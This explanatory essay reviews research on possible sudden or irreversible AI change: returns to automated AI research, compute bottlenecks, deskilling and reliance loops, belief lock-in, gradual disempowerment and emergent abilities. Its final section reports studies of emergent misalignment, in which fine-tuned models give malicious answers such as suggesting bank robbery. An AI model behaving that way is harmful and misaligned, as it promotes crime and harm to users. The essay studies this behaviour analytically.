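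Thorstad's argument is strongest against anyone who, like Good, infers an explosion from the feedback loop alone. It leaves open whether λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is greater than 1 for software. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate this ratio from the history of several kinds of software. Their central estimate is about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because there are few good records of how much effort went into each field.

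Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same kind of evidence to reply to the pessimists. They accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that AI software has improved so quickly for the effort spent on it that the ratio is probably above 1. They add that the usual estimates count only savings in compute and miss improvements that make models more capable. This is a reasonable answer to Thorstad's general argument, but the ratio decides the outcome only once AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent comes from a period when people did most of it. So *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* could be right that full automation might overcome diminishing returns, even if today's loop falls short.

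Some direct evidence now exists on the returns to research done by AI, and it favours the sceptics. METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found easy improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed.

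If this is typical, a million copies of such an agent would add much less to research than a million new researchers. But the curve comes from a single run on one narrow problem. It is also weak evidence about a better model, which might find harder improvements at the same cost.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a public product. If research needs thought and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, more thought soon stops helping, and the feedback loop stalls until someone builds more data centres. The loop can go on much longer if better thinking can replace some experiments.

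Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the company spends a larger share of its budget on whichever becomes cheaper. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the company spends a larger share on whichever becomes more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on leading AI companies to estimate whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research, based on changes in the price of compute relative to wages. They found that the two were substitutes when they counted raw compute, but complements when they allowed for the growing size of leading models.

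The same accounts can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 20 times as much per researcher. Its spending on compute doubles relative to its spending on wages. Because compute took a larger share of the budget as it became cheaper, it looks like a substitute for labour.

Now suppose that a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the leading model, and that this model has grown a hundredfold. Each experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, because it needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the earlier price. The company can run only a fifth as many experiments per researcher as before. Experiments have become more expensive and take up a larger share of the budget, so experiments and researchers look like complements.

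The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better algorithms let the same chips run a growing number of useful tests. If every important idea has to be tested at close to frontier scale, the number of tests a company can run barely grows, however many AI researchers it has.

Tom Davidson replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably limits progress less than the pessimistic estimate implies. AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and get more from small models. They could also favour lines of research that need little compute, and progress could continue as long as one such line remained open. He also points out that algorithms kept improving quickly over the past decade, even though leading models grew so much that companies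 could run few experiments at full scale.

The weakness of that last argument is that algorithms improved while compute was also growing, and some of the improvements may have depended on that growth. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithmic efficiency has multiplied by about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Some methods apparently help only at scales that used to be too expensive. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might find better algorithms but be unable to test or use them.

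Cunningham and colleagues don't think this rules out fast progress on fixed compute. Companies may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them, and a company stuck with the same chips would have strong reason to look for other methods. Past data can't show how well that search would go.

A company could test how strong the research feedback is by randomly giving some research teams extra AI labour and others extra compute, and comparing their progress. It could then check whether the ideas that worked best on small models also helped on its largest one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier first step, asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

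## Feedback through people's reliance on AI

People who hand a task over to AI get less practice at it. As their skill fades, the AI's advantage over them grows, which gives them more reason to hand over the next task. This reliance loop changes people rather than AI, and it could continue even if AI stopped improving. It could therefore make a change irreversible without speeding up AI progress, whereas the research loop could speed up progress that people were still able to stop.

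The reliance loop works only if using AI weakens people's skill or judgement, and if this makes them use AI more. Most experiments test only whether using AI weakens skill or judgement.

### Two equations and a collapse

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe the loop with two equations. H is people's capability at some kind of work, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). D is the share of the work that they delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability as a fraction of an expert's. Capability changes like this:

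rate of change of H = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The first part represents learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from the work they still do, hence the factor 1 − D, and they learn faster if they already know something, hence H + ε. The small number ε (epsilon), usually 0.01, lets complete beginners start learning. The second part represents forgetting, at a speed set by β. Forgetting increases with the share of work that people delegate. With Park and colleagues' baseline values (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), someone at 80 per cent of full capability improves if they delegate less than about a quarter of the work and gets worse if they delegate more.

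Delegation follows the other equation:

rate of change of D = γ × (K − H) × D × (1 − D) + δ × D × D × (1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H), and γ (gamma) determines how strongly they respond to the gap. They also copy each other, with strength δ (delta).

When K is below 1, this system has two stable states, one in which people have full capability and delegate nothing, and another in which they have no capability and delegate everything. People near either state drift towards it. Two societies with the same AI can therefore end up in opposite states because they started differently, which is a form of hysteresis.

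Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation and an AI that was unavailable in 5 per cent of the steps. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The drop was steepest near a K of 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. When they changed the other settings, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

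A slight improvement in AI can be enough to cause this collapse, but the collapse may still be gradual, because people lose skills only as fast as they forget them. At the rates that Park and colleagues estimate from earlier studies, skill would halve in about eight months among doctors who examine the bowel and in about 29 years among airline pilots.

### Where the threshold comes from

AI passed the threshold with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Park and colleagues' table. They estimate K by dividing a model's test scores by those of human experts and averaging over general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. K is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. If these figures are accurate, professional skill has been heading for collapse for over three years. Park and colleagues say that test scores may overstate real competence, so the true values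 could be lower. That is reasonable, but it also means that nobody knows whether today's AI has passed the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on how capable people are at the start and how much work they already delegate. In the deterministic equations, which leave out random variation, the state of full human capability disappears only when K reaches 1. If people start with 95 per cent of full capability and delegate 2 per cent of their work, they stay close to full capability for every lower value of K. The simulations instead start people at about 80 per cent, delegating 10 per cent of their work, so an AI at 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. Park and colleagues explain the early collapse by random variation that pushes people over the boundary between the two states. But the deterministic equations also produce a collapse at 0.85 when they start from the same point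 with the baseline values. The early collapse therefore doesn't require random variation, and a more skilled population could withstand a better AI.

The comparison with real data can't show whether a threshold exists. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues took one observed decline and calculated the forgetting rate, β, that would produce it. For example, a 17 per cent drop over four sessions gives a β of 0.047 per session. Because they adjusted one number to fit one data point, the formula was certain to match. The formula also describes smooth decay with no threshold.

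Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation, but it uses internet adoption to measure delegation, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

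### Relearning is quick if people practise

Park and colleagues' most alarming conclusion from the model is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain its skills. For people who start with no capability, they estimate a recovery time of about 1/(αε) = 100/α = 2,000 time units. This estimate assumes that people keep learning at the speed of a complete beginner, but in the model's equation, learning speeds up as skill returns.

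Solving the equation exactly, with delegation held at zero, gives a much shorter time of about 4.6/α, or 92 time units, for people to regain half of full capability. This calculation is not in the paper, but a separate test there gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is far closer to 92 than to 2,000. People who delegate everything take about 154 units to fall from full capability to 1 per cent of it. So in this model, skill is not much harder to regain than to lose, provided people practise.

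People become trapped because, in the delegation equation, delegation falls only if they outperform the AI by enough to outweigh the pull of what everyone else is doing. Beginners are far worse than the AI, so they go back to it as soon as they can. At a K of 0.90, a ban on AI would have to last about 135 time units before people were as good as the AI again. Reliance is irreversible in the model because people can't stop delegating for that long, but the equations leave out most of what might help them stop, such as laws, professional rules and employers who plan ahead.

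Such rules already exist in aviation, where the American regulator has advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Park and colleagues tested a similar policy in their simulations with K at 0.90. Simulated people ended with a capability of 0.159 without the policy, 0.305 when they had to do a fifth of their work without AI, and 0.528 when they had to do two fifths. Park and colleagues point out that the one-fifth rule preserves 92 per cent more capability than having no rule, but people would still lose more than two thirds of their capability.

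Recovery also depends on whether anyone is left to teach. Park and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.25 for a person who once had a skill and 0.01 for an institution that has lost it, and recovery takes nearly three times as long with the lower value. Even this may understate the difference, because a surgeon can relearn an operation from colleagues, but if every surgeon who knew it has died, someone has to reinvent it.

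### Students who use AI

Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with or without AI. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 per cent lower on an exam without it than those who had practised without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those without AI.

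This is good evidence that AI can get in the way of learning, but it doesn't show that students lost a skill they already had. They were still learning the material, and the study compared them with other students, not with their own earlier scores. Park and colleagues nevertheless use the gap between the groups to estimate a rate of forgetting. The distinction also matters for reversibility, because a student who missed something can still learn it the ordinary way.

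A newer experiment found the opposite average effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates at an American college study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with some randomly given access to AI. Those students did better on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among those who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had used it to write for them. The experiment did not randomise how students used AI, so the second group may simply have been less interested in the topic.

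Short experiments also can't show how students behave when nobody is watching. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course, covering 3.2 million learning interactions. It compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning from the word problems fell by 26.9 per cent among college students, 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also learned less. The records don't identify who used AI, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it suggests that many students delegate work to AI when they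 are free to.

Teachers can guide that choice. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which students tutored by Google's LearnLM corrected their mistakes as well as those with human tutors alone, and were better at applying what they had learned to later topics. The trial measured only short-term effects. Together with the results from Turkey, it suggests that the harm comes mainly from AI that does the work for the student, as the factor 1 − D in Park and colleagues' equation implies.

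### Doctors before, during and after AI

Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera offer a better test of lost skill, because many were already experts before AI arrived. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

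That is a relative fall of 21 per cent in something that affects patients' lives. But neither the doctors nor the patients were randomised, so differences between the patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and finds no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

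A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period when they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

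| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did better with AI and returned to their earlier level when it was removed. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Their results are compatible with a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a growth after AI was removed, while the central estimate from Poland was a fall of 31 per cent.

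The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, some of them for months. Skill might decline while doctors use AI every day and recover once they stop. The Norwegian trial can't confirm this, because it didn't test the doctors without AI during the middle phase. It was also small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far on what happens when doctors stop using AI, and it shows no lasting loss of skill.

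AI may even help beginners learn the skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

None of these medical studies tests whether doctors who lose skill then choose to rely on AI more. The evidence for that half of the loop comes mostly from elsewhere. Some of the programmers in METR's second productivity trial would no longer do certain tasks without AI. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which found that flattery from AI increases people's trust in it and dependence on it. Neither result shows that lost skill caused the extra reliance. People may rely on AI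 simply because it is pleasant or saves time, and they might then find it easier to stop than if they had lost skill.

### Errors that grow between people and machines

People's judgement can also deteriorate when they and AI learn mistakes from each other. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

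New participants then gave their own answer to each group, saw the network's answer and could change their mind. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before they worked with the network, 56.3 per cent on average while they worked with it, and 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials. A bias of three points had grown to about eleven after passing through the network. When other people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow.

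The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When there is little else to learn from the answers, a network scores better by guessing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training a network on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "sad", and that network classified every group as sad.

They went round the loop only once, however, and never trained a second network on the newly biased participants' answers. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted after people stopped seeing the network's answers. It might have faded, since people working alone began with a bias and mostly corrected it within the session. The loop can also improve judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates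 fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

### Beliefs that lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that repeated feedback between people and AI could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. AI learns what people think and repeats it to them. They mistake this for an independent opinion and become more confident, and the next AI learns from their increased confidence, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

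In their model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes new measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's stated beliefs. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The users' private measurements keep arriving, but the group never settles on the truth if

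(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, lock-in occurs if each user and the AI give each other's beliefs a weight just above 0.1. Below the threshold, new evidence eventually corrects early mistakes, but above it, confidence in the shared belief grows exponentially while evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the evidence never outweighs it. A large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because the AI may give each one less weight as the group grows.

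Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their equations imply that people could escape it by trusting the AI less. If the product fell below 1 and stayed there, the borrowed confidence would shrink with every round, and new measurements would eventually outweigh it. As in Park and colleagues' model, people stay trapped only as long as they keep relying on AI.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model debated four political and social questions through a central AI. The copies converged on extreme views every time. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the central AI and gave them no new evidence during the debates, so the simulations show that the mechanism can work but don't show that it happens among people.

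Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety turned downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one, which fits the hypothesis. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after such changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened. People might have learned which requests a new version handled well, and those who ask a chatbot about fewer subjects don't necessarily hold fewer views.

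### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if people could relearn their skills and regain their independence of judgement, they might still be unable to stop delegating to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does that work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so.

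Competition then makes it hard for companies and governments to stop relying on AI. Vinge thought it would defeat any ban on automation. The pressure to rely on AI can start before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to replace radiologists, for example, fewer will train, and hospitals will need the AI because they can't find radiologists. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It can happen even if nobody loses a skill, because a new generation never learns it.

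People could still live well without jobs if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, or if everyone owned shares in them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would make citizens depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. They compare this with countries that live mainly on oil revenue, whose governments can often ignore their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change, but not that weak ones would.

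Another reply is that AI that reliably did what its users wanted could warn them of the danger and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because each company could use a perfectly obedient AI to cut its own costs, and together the companies would still weaken the position of people in general. This is a real gap in the reply, although obedient AI would make it easier to negotiate and enforce an agreement between companies or countries.

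In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the history of technology is full of such conflicts. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they mostly describe how AI would weaken it. They do not measure how quickly institutions would stop needing people or how strong opposition would have to be to reverse the process. They explain how a gradual loss of control could become irreversible, but not how likely that is.

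Jedlička thinks resistance could lead to several outcomes, including sudden reversals and major social conflict, so including it doesn't make the future smoother. Jedlička also thinks people's expectation of very powerful AI could set off an upheaval before anyone had built it.

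## Emergent behaviour and whether it arrives suddenly

Training a language model to predict text also gives it abilities that nobody programmed, such as adding numbers or answering questions in Persian. Most of these abilities are welcome, but training can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Some people expect a sudden, irreversible change in AI to start with such behaviour.

Researchers use the word "emergence" for three things. An emergent ability is one that larger models have but smaller models lack, and that the smaller models' results did not predict. Emergent behaviour is anything a model of any size does that its designers neither specified nor intended. Collective behaviour arises among many agents (AI models that carry out tasks by running programs and using tools) and may be absent when each agent works alone. Vinge's computer network that wakes up would be an extreme case.

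These don't have to go together. Developers wanted models that could do arithmetic, so when a larger model managed it, the ability was emergent but intended. A model can also start behaving maliciously after a little extra training, without getting any larger, and agents that are harmless alone might do harm together.

The argument that emergence could change AI suddenly and irreversibly has five premises:

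1. Emergent behaviour occurs.
2. It appears suddenly.
3. Nobody could have predicted it.
4. It matters enough to alter the course of AI.
5. Nobody can remove it afterwards.

All five have to be true of the same behaviour. A sudden gain in arithmetic and an unwanted behaviour that develops slowly do not together amount to a sudden, irreversible change.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

The term "emergent abilities" became common in AI after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples from published results. Typically, models did no better than guessing below a certain level of training compute and much better above it. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) got 1 per cent of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and one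 with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

One example is the Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers thought the model's design might be the reason and suggested trying a different design of about the same size. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change, but with 540 billion parameters.

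Wei and colleagues also warned that the size at which an ability appears varies between model families and can be lowered by better data or training methods. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to do well at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. The threshold in one company's models is therefore little help in predicting the threshold in another's.

### Ten correct steps in a row

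A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and is scored as correct only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong steps |
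|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy on each step rises by about a quarter from top to bottom, while the success rate rises more than eightfold. A weaker model that gets half the steps right completes about one task in a thousand, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 tasks and seem to lack the ability altogether.

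The addition results fit this explanation. If each answer has three digits, success rates of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of individual digits right. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 percentage points for each doubling of model size between the small and middle models, and by about 13 between the middle and large models. It therefore improved slightly more slowly over the range where the published score jumped from 8 to 80 per cent.

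Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong characters instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the reported examples came. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the target exactly. The other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option most likely, and nothing otherwise. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under a score based on how much probability the model gave to the correct option.

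Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that small models got better at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. They added that this improvement did not show at what size the scores would rise sharply.

The metric effect makes jumps easier to foresee, but the jumps are still real. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, and a ten-step break-in fails if the ninth step goes wrong. A model's usefulness or danger can therefore rise steeply while its underlying skill improves steadily.

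How steeply the success rate rises depends on how fast errors fall. If the error rate on each step halves every year, success on the ten-step task goes from 11 to 35, 60 and 78 per cent over three years. Success on a 100-step task follows almost exactly the same curve a little over three years later. Making the task longer delays the rise without making it sharper, so an all-or-nothing score cannot produce an overnight change unless errors also fall very quickly.

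### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain even with finer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by training loss, their average error in predicting text, instead of by size. It tested models saved at different points in training on two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. Scores began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain value. This was still true when the score was the probability given to the correct answer, which can rise by any small amount.

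A test score that stays flat and then starts to climb has changed pace suddenly, but it has not necessarily jumped. Developers who test their models often can watch it rise.

Other researchers have looked for jumps within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and changes in vocabulary, and found that they jumped at the same time. The paper interprets this as a real reorganisation inside the model, because an artefact of one metric would not appear in all of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a mechanism. It found that performance on a task rose sharply when a model learned the task's attention patterns, meaning which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. It followed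 models of five sizes through ten training runs each, and the largest had 410 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as GPT-3.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. According to the review, it is an open question which jumps in behaviour come from real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether emergence is real or only apparent depends on the task and on how the particular model learned it.

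These are jumps in single skills, mostly in small models, and they happen during training, when nobody outside the laboratory is using the model. They could still surprise a developer between tests, but they fall far short of the broad leap in ability that the argument depends on.

### Luck between training runs

Some of the apparent suddenness may be due to chance. Training starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order, so two runs with the same model size, data and settings produce different models. Developers can seldom afford to repeat a large run, so a published curve usually shows one model at each size.

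In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models had learned a method that also worked on the longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

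Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's chance of learning a skill is 10 per cent at one size, then 30, 60 and 90 per cent at the next three. If a company trains one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, and the company will report that the skill emerged at the third size. A rival using the same methods might see it emerge at the second or the fourth. If either could afford to train a hundred models at each size, it would find that the success rate rises steadily.

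On this account, both sides of the earlier dispute are partly right. The jump is real for a given model, which either has the skill or lacks it. Models still fell into these two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error. But the size at which one company happens to see the jump has no special importance. Success does become possible at a particular size, well below the one where most runs succeed. No single-layer model learned the longer sums, and highly successful runs suddenly became possible at three layers.

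Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it at random 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, nearly every copy failed, and at 10 per cent the copies split into two groups. Above 20 per cent, all the copies did at least about as well as guessing. A model three times as large reached that level reliably on the 10 per cent mixture. However, the two groups differed mainly in whether they could answer in the multiple-choice format at all, which is a modest skill.

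If the same holds for larger models and more important skills, a new ability could appear earlier than any one company expects. If each training run has a 20 per cent chance of producing the ability and five companies train one model each, the chance that at least one model has it is about 67 per cent. Each company would most likely have concluded from its own tests that the ability was still out of reach.

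### Emergence without suddenness

Complexity scientists use "emergence" in a stricter sense that doesn't require a sudden change. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a property emergent when a system reorganises so that a new, much simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict water's flow from its pressure and total mass without tracking any of its molecules.

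A sudden jump in performance is not enough to show emergence either. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last control loop, and then work at once. Its performance is discontinuous, but nothing has emerged in their sense. To show emergence, researchers would have to look inside the model and find the simpler internal structure that produces the new ability.

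A much-discussed candidate for emergence is a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board, which nobody had shown it. But a later study described this picture as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for emergence in language models "provocative" but incomplete. They also doubt that many of the abilities are new, because text contains so much information about the world that training may have programmed them in without anyone noticing.

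If they are right, the first premise is unproven in the strict sense, but the argument doesn't depend on the strict sense. A model that deceives its users is just as dangerous if it learned to do so from a collection of rules of thumb. A surprising ability may be neither sudden nor mysterious, and a test score alone can't show whether it is either.

### What can be predicted

The evidence behind Google DeepMind's safety plans showed that forecasters can use smaller models to predict average scores over many tests quite well, but scores on single tests less well. Random variation between runs explains part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues argue that if runs split into successes and failures, a forecaster has to estimate both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will do. Fitting a single curve to one model of each size doesn't provide either estimate.

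Claims about emergence are also easier to check if researchers first rule out simple explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests asking whether a jump persists when researchers change the metric, the subset of questions or the wording of the prompt, and whether anyone can find a mechanism for it. Under such checks, some reported abilities turn out to be combinations of memory, knowledge of language and skill at inferring a task from examples in the prompt. All of these improve with model size, and researchers can measure them in advance.

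Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, may behave differently from learning to predict text. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that reason at length shift during this stage from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. This change in what a model is learning need not produce a jump in scores. When researchers used reinforcement learning to study harmful behaviour, as described below, the behaviour worsened steadily during training.

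All this concerns abilities that already have a test. Nobody can extrapolate scores on a test that doesn't exist, so the third premise is strongest for behaviour that no one has thought to look for.

### A model that learned more than bad code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues came across behaviour of this kind when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

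Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and asked them 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned.

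Safety training made little difference. Before fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on wrong advice made it broadly misaligned, much as it did the ordinary version.

The explanation seems to lie in what models learn from human writing. Wang and colleagues searched about two million features, which are patterns of activity inside the network, for those that had become stronger after fine-tuning. They narrowed these down to ten that controlled the misalignment. The most influential was active when the model processed text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made its responses malicious, and weakening it in a misaligned model made the responses less malicious.

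Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They traced the features to web pages of the kind used in training and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on bad answers apparently strengthens a malicious persona the model had already learned, rather than teaching it malice from scratch.

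The effect was unexpected, but it does not seem to have been sudden. The kind of behaviour surprised people more than how fast it appeared. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, misalignment grew as training progressed. When they mixed good and bad examples, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of bad ones.

Emergent misalignment has also become more predictable since researchers learned what to look for. The toxic feature sometimes became active before ordinary testing found anything wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any fine-tuning, and could partly predict from it how badly the model would answer each one afterwards. Neither method would have helped anyone foresee emergent misalignment before it was discovered.

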